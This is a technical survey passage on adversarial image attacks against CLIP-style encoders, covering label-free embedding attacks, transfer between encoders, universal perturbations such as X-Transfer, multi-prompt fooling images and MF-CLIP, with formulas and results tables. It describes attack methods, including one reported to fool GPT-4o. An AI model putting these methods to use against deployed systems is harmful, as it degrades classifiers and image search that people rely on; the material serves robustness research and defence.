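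At $\delta=0$ the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings is 1, its maximum, so its gradient is zero. An attack that starts at the clean image therefore has no direction to follow, which rules out plain FGSM. PGD avoids this by starting from a random point within the perturbation budget. Randomly resizing the image before each step, as Inkawhich and colleagues did, also works, because the resized image already has a slightly different embedding.

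Other versions measure the movement differently. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) uses the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average embedding of a set of images from both embeddings before taking the cosine, because some encoders' embeddings are not centred on the origin. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes an attack that compares the clean and attacked images' features at several layers of the image network. Defenders instead train encoders to keep the embedding in place under attack.

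### Why the class usually changes, and when it does not

Let $u$ be the normalised embedding of the clean image, $u'$ that of the attacked image, and $c$ the cosine between them. Then

$$u'=c\,u+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;n,$$

where $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. If the true class led rival $k$ by $m_k=u\cdot(w_y-w_k)$, its lead after the attack is

$$m_k'=c\,m_k+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;n\cdot(w_y-w_k).$$

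The attack multiplies the old lead by $c$ and adds a term that depends on $n$, a direction the attacker chose without using the classes. At $c=0$, $n$ alone determines the predicted class. If $n$ were equally likely to produce each class, the prediction would be correct one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a thousand on ImageNet. If $c$ is negative, the true class's old lead becomes a deficit before the $n$ term is added.

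The leads before the attack are also small. In the earlier worked example, "dog" led "cat" by 0.04. If the two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, turning the image embedding 3.6 degrees straight towards the border between the classes is enough to change the prediction. Unlike an attack on the head's loss, an embedding attack doesn't search for that direction, but it can turn the embedding by 90 degrees or more, so it usually crosses some class border anyway.

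A linear probe is vulnerable for the same reason, since it also takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. A nearest-neighbour classifier is also vulnerable. It gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings, and if the image's embedding has turned far enough, those training images belong to other classes.

But a large turn may not change the label. The ten class vectors of CIFAR-10 differ from one another in at most nine independent directions, while the embedding of CLIP's ViT-B/32 has 512 entries, so the attack might move the embedding almost entirely in the other directions. In the dog example, suppose that $c=0.1$ and that $n$ is perpendicular to both text vectors. The cosines fall from 0.28 and 0.24 to 0.028 and 0.024. The embedding has turned by 84 degrees and the label is still "dog", although its probability at a scale of 100 has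 dropped from 98% to 60%.

Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without captions or class labels. They targeted the features of one layer at a time, then measured the final embedding's cosine similarity to the original and the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the embedding. Attacking the sixth of twelve layers lowered the cosine to 0.6, but accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.1%. Attacking the second layer lowered the cosine to 0.4 and accuracy to 51.5%. Attacking the last layer moved the embedding furthest, to a cosine of −0.8, and left 7.5% accuracy. Attacking the eleventh layer reduced accuracy slightly more, to 6.2%, even though the cosine fell only to about 0.

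### How little the missing labels cost

With white-box access, an attacker who ignores the labels does almost as well as one who uses them. Nie and colleagues ran 50-step attacks at 4/255 on CLIP's ViT-B/16, which had 63.9% clean accuracy, the same as in their ImageNet test. PGD on the embedding cosine left 0.1% accuracy, and AutoAttack's version of PGD left 0.0%. An attack that lowers the image's cosine with the true class's prompt and ignores the rival classes also left 0.0%. These results are all too close to zero to show which objective is strongest.

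Silva and colleagues compared attacks at 2/255 on ImageNetV2, a newer test set with ImageNet's classes. Their embedding attack succeeded on 96.5–98.1% of images, depending on the network, and PGD with labels succeeded on 99.8–100%. Adding a second loss, which disrupts how the network weighs different parts of the image, raised the label-free range to 97.4–98.4%. They describe the networks only as vision transformers, so these figures may not be for CLIP's encoders. Oddly, one-step FGSM with labels did as well as PGD.

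Pulfer and colleagues attacked CLIP on ImageNetV2 with a typical pixel change of about 2.6/255, and saved the attacked images as ordinary files before testing them. Accuracy fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, and top-5 accuracy fell from 83.39% to 0.21%. Random guessing would give 0.1% and 0.5%, so the attack pushed the true class towards the bottom of the ranking, as the formula predicts when $c$ is negative.

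### Carrying the attack to other CLIP encoders

Inkawhich and colleagues tested how well embedding attacks transfer to encoders the attacker did not use. Their objective, "away from start", minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images' features, taken just before CLIP's final projection into the shared image-text space.

The experiments used eight CLIP models, three from OpenAI and five from LAION, a non-profit that trains open versions of CLIP. Six had vision transformers as image encoders, and the other two, both from LAION, had ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks. The attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using momentum and random resizing. A budget of 1/255 is enough for white-box attacks on the head's loss, but transfer attacks generally need a larger one.

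The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes. Clean accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 91.2%.

| Surrogate | Accuracy of the surrogate itself (%) | Average accuracy of the other CLIP models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.5 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.4 | 46.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 3.3 | 56.0 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 0.2 | 40.6 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 1.4 | 30.2 |
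| LAION ViT-H/14 | 1.3 | 26.6 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 | – | 15.3 |
| The same two and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | – | 10.4 |

ViT-H/14, the largest of the transformers, was the best single surrogate on average. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest its size may be the reason, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was the worst surrogate despite being larger than both ViT-B models. Results also varied widely between target models. Images made on ViT-H/14 reduced accuracy to 13.2% on LAION's ViT-L/14 and to 37.3% on the larger ConvNeXt.

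The gain from a second surrogate is slightly smaller than it appears in the table, because the pair's average excludes LAION's ViT-B/32, one of the more resistant targets. On the other six models, ViT-H/14 alone left 25.0%, while the pair left 15.3%.

Adding DINOv2 helped most against the two ConvNeXts, whose accuracy fell from 22.2% to 14.4% and from 30.6% to 18.2%. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 barely changed, from 8.4% to 8.2%. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so a shared architecture can't explain the gain against the ConvNeXts. Adding a third encoder that was trained differently may have steered the attack towards features that all these networks use.

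Accuracy under attack also depended on the classes. With ViT-H/14 as the surrogate, the other models kept an average of 39.8% accuracy on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, 26.6% on ImageNet-100, 16.4% on OxfordPets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and 5.5% on Food101 (101 dishes). Clean accuracy was at least 80% in every case. This fits the idea that turning an embedding in an arbitrary direction is more likely to move it across a decision boundary when there are more classes or the classes are more alike.

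### What happens to the attacked embeddings

Inkawhich and colleagues designed the attack to fool a detector as well as the classifier. The detector rejects an image as belonging to none of the classes if its highest class probability is below a threshold, which they set so that 95% of clean images were accepted. On ImageNet-100, ViT-H/14's detector rejected 85.3% of the images that they had attacked on that same model.

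The classifier therefore makes most of these errors with low confidence. PGD on the classification head's loss pushes an image's embedding well inside a wrong class's region, whereas an embedding attack tends to leave it far from every class. A system that rejects low-confidence images would catch many of the attacked ones, but those are images it should have recognised.

A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings for the 20-class task shows a similar pattern. At 4/255, the attacked images were mixed with the clean ones. They formed one separate cluster at 8/255 on the surrogate and at 16/255 on a model the attacker had not used. Such plots distort distances, but a single cluster suggests that the attack pushes different images in similar directions. If so, one perturbation might work on many images, as universal perturbations do.

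The team also used a program that searches for text matching an image's embedding. It described an attacked image of a train as a "bunch of luggage" and one of a red salamander as a "painting of a cat". In most of the examples, though, the text kept the general meaning but became vaguer or mentioned odd textures. A hamburger became a sandwich, and a strawberry cake became "a plate of food on a table". These are selected pictures, but they show that an embedding can move a long way and still be near the right topic.

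### Other heads and other encoders

To test other heads, Inkawhich and colleagues used the OxfordPets training images to fit linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers on top of DINOv2's ViT-L/14 and the ViT-L/16 of SWAG, another Meta encoder, which learned from weak labels. Each surrogate was a different network from its target. The "CLIP pair" in the table is LAION's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14.

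| Surrogates | DINOv2, probe (%) | DINOv2, nearest neighbours (%) | SWAG, probe (%) | SWAG, nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP pair | 38.1 | 41.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| CLIP pair and DINOv2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| CLIP pair and SWAG | 30.6 | 32.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

The choice of head changed results by at most three percentage points. The choice of encoders mattered far more. Adversarial images made on the smaller DINOv2 left SWAG with about 15% accuracy, while those made on the smaller SWAG left DINOv2 with about 70%.

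The researchers also attached both heads to LAION's CLIP ViT-L/14, but plotted confidence instead of accuracy for that model. Confidence on the attacked pet images was about as low as on unrelated images. With the zero-shot head, the same CLIP pair cut this encoder's accuracy on OxfordPets to 3.3%.

All these attacks assume that the target uses the encoder as released. Using DINOv2 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Pulfer and colleagues tested what happens when the target's owner trains the encoder further. The unchanged encoder had 0.2% accuracy on adversarial images made with the public version. Accuracy on the same images was 92.4% after the owner retrained all the weights on ImageNet, but only 10.4% after training small add-on matrices instead, a common method called LoRA that needs less compute. They did not repeat this test on CLIP.

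### Turning noise into a confident class member

The embedding attack can also run in the opposite direction, from a meaningless image to a confident prediction. Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise $x$ and a prompt $t$ for one chosen class, and looked for the change that maximises

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t)\big)-0.25\,\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the noise towards the class's text embedding. The second pushes it away from its starting point, which the researchers found helps the result transfer. The attacker needs to know only one class name.

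They made 1,000 such images for each task with the CLIP pair, using 500 steps. ViT-H/14, one of the surrogates, assigned every image to the chosen class. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was not used in the attack, did so for 77.8% of the images on OxfordPets and 94.0% on the 20-class ImageNet task. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real photographs, the OpenAI model's detector still accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of the noise images, respectively. The images have some visible structure but look nothing like photographs.

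On ViT-H/14, the noise images scored higher than nearly all the real photographs. This is possible because even a photograph that fits its caption well usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the caption, far below the maximum of 1.

### One image for many prompts

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used the same room to make single images that match many prompts at once. Given $n$ prompts, they looked for the image whose lowest cosine with any of them is as high as possible:

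$$\max_x\ \min_{k\le n}\ u(x)\cdot w_k.$$

Each step improves the match with whichever prompt currently fits worst. Optimizing the average match could produce an image that fits a few prompts very well and the others poorly.

One vector can be close to many prompts because the prompts' embeddings are close to each other. If every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, the average of $n$ embeddings has cosine similarity $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)\rho)/n}$ with each of them. For $\rho=0.6$, that is 0.78 with 25 prompts and 0.77 with 1,000. It is harder to find an image whose embedding lies near that average direction. The embeddings of photographs do not, which Freiberger and colleagues link to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

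The search used three methods. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from a random image, produced unrecognisable patterns. PGD started from a real picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15/255, which left the picture recognisable but with visible artefacts. The third method, an evolutionary search, varied the input to an image decoder and kept the variations that scored well. It used only the model's scores, so the attacker did not need CLIP's weights.

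In the first test, the ten prompts were the titles and artists of famous paintings. The real paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own prompts. A single image made by gradient descent scored at least 0.54 with all ten prompts, the PGD image at least 0.45, and the evolved image at least 0.32.

The second test used 25 ImageNet classes and CLIP's ViT-L/14. For each class, the researchers counted how many of its validation photographs had a lower cosine similarity to the class prompt than the fooling image did. The gradient-descent image scored higher than 99.92% of the photographs, or all but one of 1,250. The PGD image scored higher than 99.76% and the evolved image higher than 97.92%. On the 975 classes not used in the search, the images scored higher than 74% to 89% of photographs. A separate test suggests that related meanings explain part of this transfer to other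 classes, because images made for half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument" scored nearly as well on the other half.

The fooling images' scores fell slowly as the number of prompts grew. Even images made for all 1,000 classes scored as high as or higher than most real photographs. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also learn from images and text, were clearly vulnerable too. A CLIP model with a large ResNet encoder was somewhat less vulnerable, and its fooling images scored only as high as the real photographs.

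An image that scores 0.54 with every prompt is a danger to image search, which compares the images in a database against one prompt. A single such image could come first for dozens of unrelated searches. These percentages do not measure classification accuracy, because a zero-shot classifier picks the best prompt for each image and would still give this one only one label.

PGD gave poor results with budgets of 10/255 or less, so matching many prompts takes a much larger change to the image than causing one wrong label. It also requires moving the embedding further. The PGD image still looked like the original, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

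## Transfer between CLIP encoders and universal perturbations

The embedding attacks of Inkawhich and colleagues lowered the accuracy of CLIP encoders that were not used to compute them. An attack's tens of thousands of tiny pixel changes are computed for one encoder's weights, so the attack can work on another encoder only if that encoder reacts to some of the same changes.

### Why a perturbation carries over

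Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta\cdot g_t$. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget moves along $g_s$, which gives

$$\Delta \ell_t\approx \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

A white-box attacker would follow $g_t$ itself, so the cosine would be 1. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that transfer depends on both factors in this formula, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. It also depends on how irregular the surrogate's loss is, because an attack on an irregular loss can get stuck at a point that works only against the surrogate. Their experiments used handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, three years before CLIP. They also found that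 attacks aiming for a confident error transfer better than attacks that stop just past the class boundary, as DeepFool does.

With an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of $g_s$. If these match the signs of $g_t$ on a share $q$ of the target's gradient, weighted by magnitude, the target's loss rises by $(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1$. In the earlier worked example, a white-box attack needed a change of 0.001 to switch the prediction from dog to cat. If the signs match on 51.6% of the gradient, a transfer attack is 3.2% as efficient and needs a change of about 0.031, or 8/255. So at the budgets common in transfer attacks, the two encoders' gradient signs need to match only slightly more often than chance. The linear estimate is rough at that distance, but it shows why transfer attacks need larger budgets than white-box attacks and why they can still succeed.

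*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well gradients align between a CLIP surrogate with a vision transformer and three target models. The targets were CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and two other vision-language models, ALBEF and TCL, which process image and text together in shared layers. The researchers computed perturbations on a photograph, on random noise and on the average of all the images in the dataset, then added each one to the photograph. All three kinds fooled the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, the perturbations computed on noise or the average image lost much more of their strength than those computed on the photograph. They kept more of their strength on the convolutional CLIP. The cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients followed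 the same pattern.

A perturbation computed on noise can't depend on what the photograph shows. Part of what CLIP encoders have in common is therefore independent of the image. Yu, Cao and colleagues treat this part as a bias, because it hinders attacks on other kinds of model. They estimate it with a reference gradient $g_r$, which comes from a perturbation optimised on a nearly blank image, and subtract most of it from the main gradient $g_m$:

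$$d=g_m-\beta\,\frac{\max(g_m\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

To first order, the subtraction raises the target's loss if $g_r\cdot g_t<0$, that is, if following $g_r$ would weaken the attack on the target. With ALBEF as the surrogate and $\beta=0.9$, the success rate in one retrieval task rose from 56.93% to 70.06% on the CLIP transformer and from 59.26% to 70.88% on the convolutional CLIP. On TCL, a close relative of ALBEF, the rate fell slightly, from 93.26% to 91.89%. We would expect this pattern if related models share the subtracted part.

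The direct check on gradients is less convincing. Yu, Cao and colleagues took the difference between the final and uncorrected perturbations and measured its cosine with the target's gradient. The average was 0.0011 for the CLIP transformer and 0.0008 for the convolutional CLIP. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 colour image typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude. An average over many images can be reliably above zero and still be too small to explain a gain of more than ten points. TCL had the largest cosine, 0.0082, although the correction did not raise the success rate on TCL.

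Encoders that share an origin don't necessarily have aligned gradients. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP's ResNet-50 and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it, with a budget of 8/255. PGD on the detector reduced its detection score to zero but lowered CLIP's retrieval score by only 9%. PGD on CLIP lowered the retrieval score by 99.8% and the detection score by 15.8%. When they attacked both losses at once, the detector's gradient dominated and CLIP's retrieval score fell by only 15.7%. Perturbations that damage both models do exist within the budget, but adding the losses was a poor way to find them. Spending 6/255 on the detector first and then 2/255 on CLIP lowered the detection score by 78.8% and the retrieval score by 99.5%.

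### Keeping only the shared direction

If a surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part shared with other encoders and a part specific to that surrogate, the attacker wants to keep the shared part and cancel the specific part. Averaging gradients does this when the specific parts point in unrelated directions.

With input diversity, the attacker randomly rescales, shifts or adds noise to the image before each step and computes the gradient on the altered copy. Gradient components that depend on exact pixel positions change from copy to copy, so they tend to cancel when averaged. Momentum has a similar effect across steps. But every copy passes through the same weights, so input diversity can't remove components specific to those weights.

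*S$^4$ST* (2024) reports that, without such measures, targeted attacks on supervised classifiers quickly push the surrogate's confidence in the chosen class close to 1. The surrogate's gradient then vanishes, and the features that the surrogate and target models compute for the attacked image diverge. Attacks transferred better when these features stayed more closely aligned. Cross-entropy attacks on CLIP's zero-shot head can saturate in the same way.

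An ensemble averages over several surrogates, which can cancel what is specific to each one. In an invented example, each encoder's gradient has a shared component of length 1 and its own component of length 10 in an unrelated direction. The gradients of any two encoders then have a cosine of about 0.01. Averaging 16 surrogates shrinks their own components to a combined length of 2.5 and raises the cosine with a new target to 0.037, and averaging 64 raises it to 0.062. The cosine stays below 0.1 however many surrogates the attacker adds, because the target's own component remains.

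Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used ensembles of up to 64 supervised classifiers as surrogates for attacks at 8/255. The attacks aimed to make a classifier outside the ensemble predict a chosen class. Each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The surrogates' gradients also conflicted more as their number grew. With an ordinary momentum attack, the average gradient shrank towards zero and the attack stopped making progress, so the researchers used an optimiser that favours directions shared by the surrogates' gradients. The same approach with CLIP encoders as surrogates fooled GPT-4o on more than 90% of images.

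Some transfer attacks alter an image and its caption together. Researchers mostly test them on retrieval, where an attack succeeds if the correct match no longer ranks first. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them at 2/255 from CLIP's vision transformer to its convolutional encoder. When the task was to find an image's caption, changing only the image with PGD succeeded 5.75% of the time, and replacing one word of the caption succeeded 30.40% of the time. SGA, a well-known joint attack from 2023, reached 38.44%, and the paper's simplified version reached 55.56%. Much of this success comes from changing the caption. In zero-shot classification the user writes the prompts and the attacker has no caption to change, so these rates don't predict accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The paper also found more evidence of overfitting to the surrogate when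 it removed SGA's last step, which changes the caption a second time after changing the image. This made the attack weaker on the surrogate, ALBEF, but raised its success rate on the CLIP transformer from 32.39% to 35.71%.

### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model on most images it is added to. The attacker computes it once, on any convenient set of images, and can then add it to new images without running a model. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such perturbations for supervised classifiers in 2017.

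The first-order argument for transfer between models also applies to transfer between images. A single pattern $\delta$ changes the loss on image $x$ by about $\delta\cdot g(x)$, so it works on many images only to the extent that their gradients share a direction. This requirement is much stricter than fooling the model on one image, and universal attacks usually need a larger perturbation budget. The perturbations that Yu, Cao and colleagues computed on noise suggest that CLIP encoders have such a direction and that it transfers to other CLIP encoders.

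Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced *AdvCLIP*, the first universal attack on CLIP. They trained a generative network to produce one patch that replaces part of the image, and tested it on five CLIP encoders and eight datasets. Their attacker has the public encoder but not the version a victim has adapted from it, so the attack did not have to transfer to unrelated encoders. ETU (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) and C-PGC (2024) were designed for that harder kind of transfer, and both compute the perturbation on a single CLIP encoder. ETU's loss covers both the whole image and local regions, and its optimisation mixes images with one another and with parts of themselves.

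### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, combined universal perturbations with large ensembles. Their objective is the embedding attack from earlier, averaged over images $x$ and over a set $S$ of $k$ surrogate encoders:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 12/255}\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}\cos\big(\phi_i(x+\delta),\,\phi_i(x)\big).$$

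Each encoder is compared only with itself, so the encoders can differ in embedding length and training method. The perturbation starts at random values because the gradient is zero at $\delta=0$. One pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images gives about 1,250 steps of 0.5/255 each.

Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step would be slow. X-Transfer instead picks a few from a large pool each time, using a rule developed for gamblers who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder gets the score

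$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

and the $k$ encoders with the highest scores form $S$ for that step. $R_i$ is a running average of the cosine for encoder $i$, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation does not yet fool. The second term favours encoders that have had few turns: $n_i$ counts the turns of encoder $i$ and $n$ those of all encoders.

The pools hold 16, 32 or 64 encoders, with $k$ set to 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The smallest pool has four ResNets, four ConvNeXts and four vision transformers in each of two sizes. The larger pools add more transformers, including very large ones. With the pool of 16, selecting one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

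Using a pool of surrogates matters more than the rule for selecting among them. Averaged over eight datasets, the success rate was 48.4% with a single fixed surrogate, 66.9% when Huang and colleagues picked four of the 16 encoders at random at each step, and 69.2% with the scoring rule. Random selection thus achieved almost nine-tenths of the scoring rule's gain over the fixed surrogate. One reason may be the size of the rule's second term. Even at the end of the run, it gives an encoder selected an average number of times a bonus of about 0.23, which is large for a score based on cosines and keeps selection fairly even.

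A larger pool does not help every objective. With ETU's loss and the same pool and selection rule, the average was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% for ETU itself.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP-style encoders: five from OpenAI and one each from the SigLIP, EVA, CLIPA and MetaCLIP families. They define the success rate as the relative drop in accuracy, so a rate of 60% means an encoder keeps 40% of its clean accuracy. The table gives averages over the nine encoders.

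| Perturbation | Surrogates | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) | Average of eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| ETU | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 70.2 | 34.1 | 49.8 |
| C-PGC, best version | OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| X-Transfer objective | one encoder | 72.7 | 31.2 | 48.4 |
| X-Transfer | pool of 16 | 86.6 | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| X-Transfer | pool of 32 | 86.9 | 62.8 | 73.6 |
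| X-Transfer | pool of 64 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 75.6 |

Attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are already close to their maximum. A model that gives every image the same label is still right on a tenth of them, so the attack success rate can hardly exceed 89% for an encoder with 90% clean accuracy. An X-Transfer perturbation nearly had this effect on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which labelled 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images "ship" and another 8.6% "airplane". The perturbation has 224 by 224 pixels, so the team most likely added it after enlarging the images, which makes the attack stronger.

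On ImageNet, an encoder with 75% clean accuracy would keep about 27% accuracy at the average rate for the largest pool. A white-box attack computed for each image leaves almost no accuracy at 1/255, a twelfth of the budget. The errors are more varied than on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/14's most common prediction was "jay", for 18% of the images.

The gain from each doubling of the pool fell from 4.4 points to 2.0 on average, slower growth than Liu, Chen and colleagues' logarithmic law. Several of the 64 encoders are near duplicates, such as three versions of one large ConvNeXt, so the pool contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. The pools also differ in the kinds of encoder they include, and $k$ grows with the pool.

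None of the nine tested encoders is in a pool, but some are closely related to models that are. The largest pool includes smaller models from the MetaCLIP family, trained on the same data as the MetaCLIP target. A real attacker could also have related models, because most public encoders come from a few families.

The surrogate's architecture also affected transfer. Perturbations from ResNet surrogates transferred poorly to vision transformers, while those from transformers also worked on ResNets. The choice of images used to generate the perturbations mattered less. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO lowered the success rate with the pool of 16 from 56.0% to 53.1% on ImageNet and from 86.6% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10.

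The patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text. Surrogates fine-tuned on aerial photographs produced patterns that resemble those photographs, whichever images the team used to compute them. This suggests that the patterns reflect the encoders' training data. CLIP doesn't label them as buildings, though, and its most common label on a dataset of scenes was "cheese factory".

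### Targets, patches and the $L_2$ norm

In the targeted version, the attacker writes a sentence and maximises the cosine similarity between its text embedding and the embedding of the perturbed image. Huang and colleagues added the sentence to the list of class prompts and counted a success if it had the highest similarity to the image. Over ten sentences, the perturbation succeeded on at least 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images with every pool. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten, the success rate rose from 50.1% with the pool of 16 to 57.2% with the pool of 64. Pushing all images towards one sentence is therefore not much harder than pushing them away from their own embeddings, perhaps because a single pattern tends to move different images in similar directions anyway.

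The other two versions drop the $L_\infty$ limit. For the $L_2$ version, the team adds $c\,\|\delta\|_2$ to the loss, which makes large perturbations costly without forbidding them. For the patch version, they learn a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and form

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A penalty on the sum of the mask's values keeps the patch small. Where $m$ is 1, the patch replaces the image completely.

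As the pool grew from 16 to 64 encoders, the success rate on ImageNet rose from 64.6% to 88.5% for the $L_2$ version and from 48.1% to 99.9% for the patch. But the researchers also lowered the penalties for the larger pools, from 0.025 to 0.015 for $L_2$ and to a third of the original value for the mask. The lower penalties may have allowed larger perturbations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger pools themselves.

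These versions did far more damage than the $L_\infty$ version to encoders with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked images. Huang and colleagues tested two such encoders: TeCoA, which was fine-tuned with ImageNet labels, and FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned without labels. Both were fine-tuned against $L_\infty$ attacks of 2/255. The first column of results is for the nine ordinary encoders and the pool of 64.

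| Perturbation | Ordinary encoders, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet (%) | FARE, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet (%) | TeCoA, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 12/255 | 87.6 / 63.4 | 14.2 / 5.9 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| $L_2$ | 88.2 / 88.5 | 76.1 / 47.4 | 27.0 / 13.9 |
| Patch | 88.6 / 99.9 | 88.8 / 99.9 | 88.5 / 99.9 |

Fine-tuning stopped most of the $L_\infty$ attack even at six times the budget used in training. It reduced the effect of the $L_2$ perturbation, much more for TeCoA than for FARE, and had no visible effect on the patch. Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoders resist only the kind of attack they were trained on. The size of the perturbations could also explain the results, since neither the $L_2$ perturbation nor the patch has a fixed limit. An $L_\infty$ perturbation of 12/255 has an $L_2$ norm of at most 18.3 at this resolution, so testing an $L_2$ perturbation limited to that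 norm would distinguish between the two explanations.

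## Transfer between supervised classifiers and CLIP encoders

X-Transfer uses CLIP-style encoders as both surrogates and targets. An attacker might instead use a CLIP encoder to attack a supervised classifier, or the reverse. The results can differ between the two directions. In the first-order formula for transfer, swapping the surrogate and target leaves the cosine between their gradients unchanged but changes the size of the target's gradient.

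### From CLIP to supervised classifiers

An attacker can use CLIP as a surrogate without the victim's training data because CLIP can classify images into any list of named classes. However, *MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared two surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones and found that unmodified CLIP produced less transferable attacks than the network trained on ImageNet.

They attribute this to narrow margins between similar classes. In a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's embeddings of OxfordPets, cats and dogs form two clear clusters, but the breeds within each cluster lie close together. Narrow margins make CLIP easy to fool, but a perturbation that only just crosses one of CLIP's class boundaries may barely change the features another classifier uses.

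MF-CLIP, short for margin-based fine-tuned CLIP, widens these margins before the attack. The attacker adds a classification layer to the image encoder and trains the whole network with the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r\cos(\alpha_y+m)}}{e^{r\cos(\alpha_y+m)}+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{r\cos\alpha_k}},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the image embedding and the weight vector of class $k$, and $r$ is the embedding's length. The constant $m$ is 0.15 radians, or 8.6 degrees. It makes the image count as further from its own class than it really is, so training has to pull it closer to that class to compensate. The attacker then trains a second network, a generator, to produce perturbations of up to 16/255 that the fine-tuned encoder misclassifies.

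The table gives the results for three convolutional targets. Zhang and colleagues define success as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. A fall from 80% to 20% therefore counts as 60 percentage points, whereas the attack success rate used elsewhere would be 75%.

| Dataset | EfficientNet-B0 | RegNetX-1.6GF | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| StanfordCars | 66.7 | 75.6 | 55.7 |
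| OxfordPets | 30.5 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Food101 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 41.0 | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.8 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 27.7 |
| Average of these seven | 53.6 | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet | 60.0 | 59.4 | 57.1 |

The best competing method lowered accuracy by an average of 38.3 to 41.8 points on the seven smaller datasets. But MF-CLIP had an advantage because, by default, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same labelled test images they then attacked. When they used only a tenth of those images on Flowers102, MF-CLIP lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points instead of 47 to 61, which was still more than the competing methods did.

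Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the generator contributes more to the improvement than the fine-tuning does, although they credit the fine-tuning. When they replaced an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with the fine-tuned CLIP as the surrogate for four existing attacks, the attacks gained only 4 to 8 points, averaged over the seven datasets. MF-CLIP, which uses the same fine-tuned encoder with the generator, beat all four attacks by at least 25 points.

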